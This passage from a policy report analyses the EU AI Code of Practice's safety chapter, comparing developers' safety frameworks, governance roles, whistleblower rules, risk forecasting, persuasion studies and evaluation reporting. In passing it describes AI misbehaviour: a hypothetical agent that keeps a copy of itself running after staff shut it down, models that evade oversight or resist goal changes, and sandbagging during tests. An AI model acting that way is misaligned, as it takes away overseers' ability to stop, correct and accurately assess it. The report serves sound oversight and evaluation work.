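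A dated goal with a stated test is more useful to outsiders than a vague promise to invest in safety. It is still weaker than a rule, because a company can miss a goal without clearly violating its framework.

The other new element is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the overall level of risk from its models and explains whether it believes the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has sections on the coverage of unreleased models, the review before Anthropic uses a model internally, and changes to the policy since the previous report. It also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's model, of the risk assessment. That review doesn't deserve much weight as an independent check, since the assessment is partly about whether Claude can be trusted.

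Anthropic has also published something close to the Code's adherence assessment. In October 2024, it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its policy during the first year:

- it completed one round of evaluations three days late;
- it replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update;
- some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step;
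- it did not design the tests in one domain to establish the safety buffer that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval to six months, arguing that a tighter schedule would lead to rushed tests. The argument is reasonable, but the change shows that a company can resolve a breach by relaxing the rule it broke. The Code partly guards against this by requiring the same assessment to cover both whether the company followed its rules and whether those rules are adequate.

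### How other companies trigger, approve and change their frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, so these arrangements may change.

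The other large developers had also published frameworks by the end of summer 2025, and these differed more in their triggers than in their overall structure. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" and early-warning tests meant to show when a model is approaching one. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to repeat the tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, the company first screens models for early signs of dangerous capabilities, and only models that show such signs get a deeper assessment. Amazon's framework, from the same month, sets capability thresholds and calls for new tests before a major update to a model already in use.

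Meta's February 2025 framework instead starts from catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. Meta then asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of those scenarios. xAI's August 2025 framework set numerical limits in some areas. For example, its model was to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects. A numerical limit makes it easy to tell whether a company has kept its word, but it is only as good as the benchmark used to measure it. Meta's approach is closer to what people worry about, but it leaves much more to the judgement of the person applying it.

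Microsoft, like OpenAI, gives the final decision to executives or their delegates. This is the usual arrangement, and the Code permits it. But the people who approve a release are then often also responsible for the company's commercial results, a problem that Commitment 8 addresses.

A company can generally amend its framework by the same kind of internal decision. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No outsider had to consent. The Code doesn't require outside consent either, but a signatory has to explain each change to a supervisor that can compare the old text with the new one. The AI Office has also begun to comment on particular provisions. According to the German-language article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*,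 it told companies at a July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce to use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances. These clauses let companies relax safeguards because comparable models are already available.

Mistral has the same duties under the Code as the American signatories for any model with systemic risk. The Code does not require signatories to publish their full frameworks, so the AI Office could be the only body outside some companies with a complete copy.

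### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic does not intend its Responsible Scaling Policy to meet every legal duty. Where the law goes beyond or differs from the policy, the company writes separate documents, including one for California's SB 53. One reason is that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, while Anthropic uses the phrase in its ordinary sense.

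Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The Code also requires signatories to set risk tiers for large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so Anthropic needs further text to satisfy it.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaints, including that Anthropic was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its main policy. Calvin also objected that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models before or without releasing them. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, so his complaint is presumably that the provisions are too loose, not that the framework omits the subject. Anthropic's August Risk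 Report, by contrast, has a section on review before internal deployment.

Under SB 53, the state can penalise a developer that fails to follow the framework it publishes. A company with both a compliance document and a voluntary policy therefore has an incentive to put its firmest promises in the voluntary one, where breaking them has lighter consequences. Separating the documents is also defensible, because lawyers would remove most of a company's ambitions if every one could lead to a penalty. A separate compliance document lets the company keep those ambitions in its main policy. A reader who wants to know what a company must do, rather than what it hopes to do, should start with the compliance document.

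Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported on 31 July 2026 that OpenAI had publicly outlined how its existing work on safety, security and transparency matches the Code. The Commission's power to impose fines began two days later. Such an outline helps readers find the relevant practices, but it is the company's own account of its compliance.

### The four responsibilities

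Large banks and industrial companies often organise risk management in "three lines of defence". The managers who run a business are responsible for its risks, a separate risk department supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check both. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers use this structure, alongside audits and adversarial testing, to subject decisions to "effective challenge" and avoid groupthink. Measure 8.1 of the Code is similar but adds the body that oversees the executives.

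The measure lets companies allocate four responsibilities as suits their structure. It also describes an arrangement that, if appropriate to the risks, creates a presumption that the company complies:

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it under the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and mitigates risk | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body |
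| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run core activities such as research or products, with duties passed down to their managers |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and conduct risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the supervisory body whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function and outside help as appropriate |

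Suppose a company's head of research wants to release a model on Friday, but one cyber test is still running. The head of research owns the risk and can delay the release, but would be blamed for a late launch. The chief risk officer, who is not responsible for the launch, can object. Months later, an internal auditor can check whether the company followed its framework that week and report directly to the board. If one person held all three posts, that person could release the model before the test finished, approve the decision and later certify that the company had followed its framework.

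The requirements are lighter for small and medium-sized companies. One board member can take on most of the oversight, the executive responsible for support and monitoring need not be separate from research and products, and the board can provide assurance by reviewing the processes periodically. This is sensible for a company of 80 people, but it removes much of the independence at a stage when an ambitious founder may be hardest to challenge.

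The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, explains how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It covers all three of the commitment's measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It interprets each provision using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the provision's purpose. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, under which an interpretation should give a rule practical effect. It compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and sets priorities for each measure, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

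How the Code is interpreted can change what satisfies it. For instance, the Code allows a "suitable independent body" to carry out oversight. An advisory council of distinguished outsiders might seem to qualify under the ordinary meaning of those words. But if the purpose of oversight is to catch executives' mistakes, a council that cannot demand documents is a poor candidate, even if its members are independent.

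### Anthropic's arrangements against Measure 8.1

Readers can also use the conditions in Measure 8.1 to roughly check a company's published arrangements. Anthropic is a good example because it has disclosed a fair amount about its governance.

Oversight is the easiest responsibility to find at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect members of its board. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the Trust regularly, and the Trust has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. These powers concern the reports more than the day-to-day processes behind them. The board also has an oversight role.

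Anthropic also named a senior risk owner in October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the Code, the owner of a risk should be an executive who also runs activities that create it, and a chief science officer fits that description well. The revision log does not show which product and research managers hold the lower-level duties.

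The same appointment is a problem for support and monitoring, because the executive in that role must not also be responsible for research or product development. In 2024 Anthropic was also recruiting a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the day-to-day work. That person could fill the role if they belonged to the executive management and had no research duties, but not if they were a coordinator working for the chief science officer. The company's security plans from the same period included an Executive Risk Council, but its task was to oversee security programmes. None of these arrangements clearly provides the independent executive that the Code describes.

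Anthropic has assurance in part, since external reviewers can examine its Risk Reports and give the Trust and the board an outside view. But under the Code, outside assurance supports an internal audit function or its equivalent, and the revision log lists no such function for the policy. An external reviewer reading a finished report may also miss things an internal auditor would see, such as a test that staff abandoned because the results were awkward.

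This does not show that Anthropic is in breach. The presumption is only one way to satisfy Measure 8.1, and the company may have appointed people without announcing it. It must describe its allocation of responsibilities in the framework it gives the AI Office, and the Office can ask about any role that seems missing.

### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires a company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of people, money, information and computing power to those responsible for risk. The safety team may have to compete for computing power, because a thorough evaluation can need the same chips that the company wants for training its next model or serving customers. The Code says these resources must be "appropriate" to the risks but sets no minimum for any of them, and an outsider can't easily judge what is appropriate without seeing the company's budget.

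Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture" and lists possible signs of one, such as leaders explaining the framework to staff, people being able to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and employees saying in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns. Another sign is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports.

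These signs are easy to misread. A reporting channel that nobody uses might mean nothing is wrong or everyone is afraid to use it. A burst of reports might mean the culture is healthy or the company is in trouble. A survey is most informative when a company repeats the same questions for several years and compares its safety staff's answers with everyone else's. Even then, employees who believe in the company's mission and own valuable shares may be sincerely comfortable with risks that worry outsiders.

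### Whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who can tell that a company has departed from its framework. Barrett and colleagues recommend protecting insiders who report "perceived serious problems" with AI systems, which would include those who turn out to be wrong.

The Code lists two whistleblowing practices as examples of a healthy culture, not as separate obligations. The first is that the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for instance by publishing it. The second is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the competent authorities information about systemic risks, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile working environment. The wording refers to a person "publishing or providing information"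 to competent authorities, so it is unclear whether it covers an employee who goes to a newspaper.

The binding protection comes from the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who report breaches of the law, so it may not cover an AI researcher who reports something dangerous but legal. In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called whistleblower protection a gap in the law. They recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office that would allow anonymous communication and give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels, including response deadlines, options for public disclosure and clarity about trade secrets. The Commission opened a channel for reports to the AI Office in November 2025.

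California's SB 53 covers fewer people but gives them stronger rights. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents as part of their job, and they can report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. An engineer who discovers the same danger while doing other work may not qualify for these protections.

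Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy forbids retaliation. The version it released internally in February 2026 and published in March added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which is useful because they are often unsure whether a rule applies. But the fewer binding commitments the company makes, the fewer breaches there are to report. Under the earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, an employee could have reported that Anthropic was training a model without the required safeguards. Where a rule has since become a goal, failing to meet it may no longer be a violation that an employee can report.

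## Identifying risks and forecasting when they will arise

A safety framework describes how a company handles risk in general. Under Commitment 2 of the Code, the company must then work out which systemic risks a particular model poses. It does an open-ended search for risks, adds four that the Code names, and writes scenarios for each risk on the resulting list.

### The open search

In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the company starts by listing possible risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It must draw on a long list of examples, including discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, concentration of power, and harm to non-human welfare. It must also consider incidents and near misses involving similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its Scientific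 Panel.

The company then examines where each candidate risk could come from. The Code lists three kinds of source. The first is the model's capabilities, such as planning over long periods or evading human oversight. The second is its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, such as inventing facts or resisting changes to its goals. The third is mostly conditions of use, including the tools the model can access, the number of people using it and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

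The same model can be much more dangerous in one setting than in another. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* observes that evaluations of biological risk have largely concentrated on standard external deployment and have covered other settings, such as trusted access programmes, less consistently. These programmes can give vetted scientists abilities that are unavailable in the public version, so a company that considers only its public product could miss the version most useful to a malicious biologist.

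Finally, the company decides which candidate risks are systemic. A systemic risk must meet the AI Act's definition, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Other characteristics strengthen the case, such as harm that is hard to reverse or could happen faster than anyone can respond. Companies should also extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research, so a small user base today is a poor reason to dismiss a risk.

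### The four risks on every list

Every signatory must assess four risks, regardless of which risks it identifies itself. The scenarios in the table are illustrations and do not come from the Code.

| Risk | What the Code covers | A possible scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Attacks or accidents, including where a model makes weapons much easier to obtain or more damaging | A small group with little training uses a model to get past repeated failures in making a toxin |
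| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | A criminal gang uses a model to find and exploit flaws in hospital software in several countries |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | An AI agent that maintains a company's servers keeps a copy of itself running after staff shut it down |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | A campaign uses invented personas to hold a million private conversations with voters before a referendum |

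Two days after the Commission published the Code, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) reported that no company's framework comprehensively addressed all four of the systemic risks the Code specifies. Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation and lacked comprehensive risk management for cyber offence, while Meta's framework omitted loss of control. These findings predate the application of the Act's duties, and companies have since revised their frameworks.

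Companies' public policies also don't reliably show which risks they now cover. Anthropic's still has no thresholds for cyber offence or manipulation, but the full framework that the AI Office holds may well include risks missing from the public policy. Meta has not signed the code, so it does not have to organise its framework around these four risks.

For each of the four risks, a signatory needs scenarios, an analysis of the risk and at least one measurable risk tier that its model has not yet reached, so mentioning the risk in a policy is not enough. A company that promises to "monitor" manipulation without saying what result would change its plans has not met that standard.

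### What scenarios are for

The Code requires, in a single sentence, an appropriate number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, but much of the later work depends on them. Companies build their risk models on the scenarios, and testers trying to draw out what a model can do must match the skill of the attackers in them. If a company's only cyber scenario involves a lone amateur, its testers can stop at the tricks an amateur would know, whereas a scenario with an experienced criminal group requires them to build better tools and try much harder.

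Scenarios can also reduce a company's workload. The Code exempts a model from some requirements if it is at least as safe as an earlier model that meets certain conditions. One test is whether the company can reasonably foresee a scenario for the new model that differs materially from the earlier model's scenarios. Vague scenarios make this test easier to pass, because almost anything a new model does will fit under "an attacker uses the model to cause harm".

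A company therefore has some reason to write few scenarios, with weak attackers and little detail. The AI Office can learn a lot by asking who the attacker is, what tools they have and what the company left out.

### Why harmful manipulation is hard to fit

Risk tiers work best when a capability leads to a recognisable disaster. Most people would agree that a model has crossed a risk threshold if it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, even if they disagree about exactly where the threshold is. Harm from manipulation is harder to place in a tier because it can be spread over a very large number of conversations, each of which might influence one person slightly. Any damage would appear only in the total, where it is hard to separate from the effects of news, advertising and friends.

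There is also no agreed threshold for too much influence. Suppose a model shifts a million people's views on immigration by two points on a 100-point scale. How harmful this is, if at all, depends on who was behind it, whether the claims were true and whether people knew they were talking to a machine. A public health agency could use the same ability to encourage vaccination. The Code's phrase "strategic distortion" excludes honest argument, but the phrase provides no way to distinguish the two in a test.

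A company could respond to these difficulties by using another acceptance criterion instead of tiers for a risk it found through the open search. The Code does not allow this for the four named risks, so a signatory has to define a measurable tier for manipulation even though there is no agreement on what to measure.

### Measuring persuasion

Researchers can at least measure how persuasive a model is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

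In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. In the first experiment, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best of them could win up to £1,000.

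| Human persuaders | Shift against control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them, reading its instructions and seeing what it would have written in their place. They still lost, and their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader's estimate exceeded the AI average.

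The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held an AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

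In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. People can report a changed attitude in a survey without giving anything up, so a result with real money, even a small amount, is more convincing.

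The effects faded, however. Five to ten months after the attitude experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

These results show that a company could define a measurable tier for persuasion, such as "more persuasive than elite human debaters in a text conversation". But the AI systems in the study had already passed that level as a group, and the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. A company would have to choose a higher tier, for example an effect that remains large after six months, or a model that persuades equally well when restricted to short messages. A company could measure either, but neither is obviously the point at which persuasion becomes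 a systemic risk.

The study also did not measure manipulation as the Code defines it. The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to a long conversation, whereas a real campaign would struggle to hold people's attention for 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how often people encounter a message may matter more than how persuasive each message is. A company would therefore need to combine a persuasion score with evidence about accuracy, disclosure and reach, and reach depends more on how people use the model than on the model itself.

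### Forecasting the next tier

A company that identifies a risk only after its model poses it may have no time to build safeguards. Measure 1.1 therefore requires signatories to estimate in their frameworks, for each systemic risk with tiers, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

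Suppose a developer has three tiers for cyber offence and its best model has reached the first. The developer might forecast a 20 per cent chance of reaching the second tier by March, 50 per cent by September and 85 per cent by the following March. If the safeguards for the second tier take nine months to build, the developer should start now, because waiting for a test result would leave it with a finished model it could not safely release.

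The AI Office can also check the forecast later. A company that repeatedly predicts it will reach a tier in two years and gets there in six months is either bad at forecasting or has a reason to make the tier seem further away. The Code does not set a standard of accuracy, but it asks companies to use their best efforts to gather information for these estimates after release. If the next tier is far above the current one, a company can honestly forecast that it is years away while its models become much more dangerous in the meantime.

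The Signatory Taskforce discussed forecasting at its third meeting, on 27 March 2026. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants considered combining different companies' estimates into an industry-wide view that they could update regularly and use in risk assessments. The Code already lets companies take such combined estimates into account. Research organisations presented approaches to forecasting and risk evaluation, and participants expected further work on the methods.

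Pooling helps if each company sees part of the picture, and an average can cancel out individual mistakes. But companies define their tiers differently, so they would first have to agree on a common level of capability to forecast. They would also need to be clear about what the combined number means. Suppose three companies give chances of 20, 40 and 60 per cent that one of their own models will reach a given cyber level by the end of next year. The average is 40 per cent. The chance that at least one of them gets there is much higher:

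$$1 - (0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.4) \approx 0.81$$

That assumes the three are independent, which they probably aren't, since rivals use similar methods and chips. The true figure could be closer to 60 per cent, the lowest it can be if the individual estimates are right. A government preparing for attacks should care most about when the first company gets there. Each company still needs its own forecast to plan its safeguards, but may not want competitors to see it. The AI Office could collect the estimates confidentially and share only the combined result.

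The Taskforce also discussed manipulation at its March meeting. CADE reports that it considered how to define realistic scenarios involving chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content, which developers could then simulate in tests. This is a sensible place to start, because a private conversation with a chatbot influences people differently from large numbers of generated articles. Developers will still learn little from simulations about how many people a campaign would reach. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that at the next meeting, in July, the AI Office described how companies can analyse the use of a model after release. Because the harm from manipulation builds up over many conversations, that evidence may be more useful than another laboratory test.

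### Does the fixed list crowd out other risks?

A company with a limited number of testers will give priority to the risks it must assess. Outside research may favour the same risks. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, describes benchmarks for systemic risks as still in development, with initiatives emerging for categories such as the Code's four. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework, based mainly on the Code, for potential catastrophic risks. Companies and outside researchers could easily pay less attention to harm to fundamental rights. The members of the European Parliament who objected to the third draft feared something similar.

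The usual reply is that the open search covers these harms. Fundamental rights are one of its five headings, and the examples that companies must draw on include discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. If a company concludes that such a risk is systemic, it must analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable, as it would for the risk of a cyberattack. The named risks also cover some harms to rights, since the Code's description of manipulation includes exploitation based on protected characteristics.

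The reply is only partly convincing, because a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A frontier model might be able to work out the political views of millions of people from scattered, anonymous posts. If weaker models can't do this, the risk to privacy is new, and the open search should identify it. A model that recruitment firms across Europe use to rank job applicants might mark down older women without anyone noticing. This could harm far more people, but much weaker models can discriminate in the same way, so a company could reasonably conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and drop it from the list.

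In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter asked the Commission to state clearly that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks specific to frontier models. There is a good case for this limit, because other EU laws, including those on discrimination and data protection, apply alongside the Code, and a chapter that covered every harm from AI would leave less time for the dangers that only the most advanced models pose. But the limit also means that the open search was never going to cover fundamental rights in general.

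Companies also face looser requirements for unlisted risks after identifying them. If a company decides that tiers are unsuitable for such a risk, it can use other criteria, and then does not have to forecast when the risk will grow. The AI Office could use companies' decision records to count how many signatories have identified a systemic risk beyond the four on the fixed list. If almost none have, the open search is probably adding little.

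## Evaluating models and estimating risk

Once a company has listed the risks from a model and written scenarios for them, Commitment 3 of the Code requires it to work out how likely and severe each one is. Under Measures 3.1 to 3.4, the company must gather background information, test the model, trace the paths from the model to the harm, and estimate the risk. Monitoring after release adds evidence to the same analysis.

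### Background information

Measure 3.1 covers information that does not depend on any particular model. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the suggested methods include literature reviews, market analyses, searches of incident databases, interviews with experts and surveys of people affected by models. The company chooses which methods to use and searches as widely as the risk warrants.

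The Code requires a company to use the findings of its background research when it designs its tests. If police reports showed that criminals use AI mainly to write convincing emails and rarely to write malicious software, a company that tested only for malicious software would miss the more common danger. Background research also provides figures for the risk estimate that model tests cannot, such as how many people attempt an attack each year and how often they succeed without AI.

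### What counts as a rigorous test

Under Measure 3.2, companies must test what a model can do, what it tends to do, what its tools and setting allow, and what effects it has. The Code's examples of methods include question sets, uplift studies, simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers give a bad trait to study it. Some testing must be open-ended, because a fixed benchmark can reveal only the abilities its designers thought to look for.

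Appendix 3 requires tests to be rigorous, meaning that they have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate within the test, which requires large enough samples, repeated runs and a model that was not trained on the questions. It has external validity if the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. It is reproducible if other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

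These three requirements can conflict. A set of 500 multiple-choice questions is easy to reproduce but doesn't resemble a real attack. A month-long exercise in which experts try to break into a copy of a hospital network is far more realistic, but few outsiders could afford to repeat it. The Code does not rank the requirements, so a company will probably need several kinds of test for each serious risk.

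### Drawing out everything a model can do

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Appendix 3 therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of missing an ability and of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Testers can give the model more computing time for each answer, connect it to tools, write better prompts, or train it further on similar tasks.

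Testers must match the skill of the attackers in the company's scenarios and examine the model in the form people will use. A company that plans to sell a model as a coding agent with internet access cannot rely on tests of the same model as a chatbot.

The people who run the tests need technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code accepts a relevant doctorate, a recognised evaluation method they developed, or three years of work in the field as evidence of this. They must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, which the Code considers to be 20 business days for most tests. They need computing power to repeat runs, and engineering help to find software faults and refusals that lower the scores. OpenAI had to decide how to count refusals by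 GPT-6 Astra, a problem it would have largely avoided by testing a version trained not to refuse.

Better elicitation reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability but cannot eliminate it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, so most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. It cites Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which all warned in 2025 that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. A company with inconclusive test results still has to decide whether to apply stronger safeguards.

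### The lighter route for similar models

Full testing of every small update would use up staff who could be examining a new flagship model. Appendix 2 of the Code therefore offers a lighter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company compares the two for each risk separately, and the new model must meet three conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different scenario for the risk;
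- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, within a negligible margin of error;
- the company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in the comparison. In return, it does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company does not have to update its report to the AI Office every six months. The company still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks.

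The reference model has usually been through a full assessment, but a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also qualify if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. This exception should matter less each year, because new flagship models will score well above the old ones.

A longer-lasting problem is that companies may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. Suppose a company releases eight updates, each 2 per cent better than the last, and uses each one as the reference for the next. The eighth would be about 17 per cent better than the original model, although no single comparison would have shown a meaningful change. Each update would have to complete the Code's assessment process before it could serve as a reference, but much of that assessment could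 rest on the previous comparison. The AI Office could guard against this by asking companies to compare each update with the last model that outsiders tested.

If a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence suggests it is dangerous, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### What readers can check

Signatories must give the AI Office all relevant test results, explain how they ran and scored each test, and supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs per test. Five samples will usually reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If the model refused to answer in 30 per cent of runs, there is about an 83 per cent chance that the samples would include a refusal. If a software fault spoiled 2 per cent of runs, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that they would include a spoiled run. The AI Office can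 ask for more samples.

The public has to rely on system cards and similar reports. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the biology tests in one of Anthropic's system cards from that year. One group included questions about virology and laboratory skills, and a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. A second group, for Anthropic's fourth safety level, tested whether the model could substantially accelerate advanced or state-scale biological research. Anthropic used "rule-in" and "rule-out" thresholds. A score above the rule-in threshold suggests that the model has the ability, a score below the rule-out threshold suggests that it does not, and a score in between is inconclusive.

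A threshold is of little use to readers who do not know what the test involved. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives. Under STREAM, a report should describe the threat, the number and type of questions, the scoring, the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation methods. It should also give the uncertainty in the results, a human score for comparison, and the evidence that would change the company's conclusion. If a detail would help an attacker, the company can instead show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could score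 well by describing a poor test in full.

Two months later, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available.

| Report | Examples of the tests | What readers could not check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Virology troubleshooting, laboratory protocols, long answers on biological threats | How far an easier question format affected the virology score |
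| Claude Opus 4 | Virology troubleshooting, bioweapons knowledge, creative biology | What the 33 private questions on bioweapons involved |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology troubleshooting, laboratory skills, proxy questions about weapons | How the model compared with human experts |

Of the 23 criteria in the summary, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and giving full details of elicitation.

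The virology test in the o3 report shows how much such details can matter. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as its predecessor o1. A reader could reasonably have concluded that virology skills had stopped improving. But when the test's developer, SecureBio, later gave both models the harder format it recommends, in which they must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

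For Gemini, Reed and colleagues added the missing human expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on three more. The virology comparison needs caution because the experts took a harder version of the test than the model did.

A short test also leaves a lot of uncertainty, which most readers won't notice if the report gives only a percentage. If a model answers 24 of 33 questions correctly, its score is 73 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 85 per cent. A company with a threshold of 80 per cent could not be confident whether the model was above or below it.

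All three reports show what careful companies did before STREAM and the Code existed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) has since proposed that developers publish scores for people alone, the model alone and the two together, with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. The EvalEval project has also introduced Evaluation Cards, a common format for results from developers and third parties, and lets anyone report a wrong or missing number if they have a source. However, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), even the fuller safety frameworks that companies published before the 2026 legal deadlines sometimes lack quantitative thresholds to compare scores against.

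### A trial in a real laboratory

Benchmarks of biological knowledge cannot show whether a model helps someone who has to handle cells and chemicals. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this question with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

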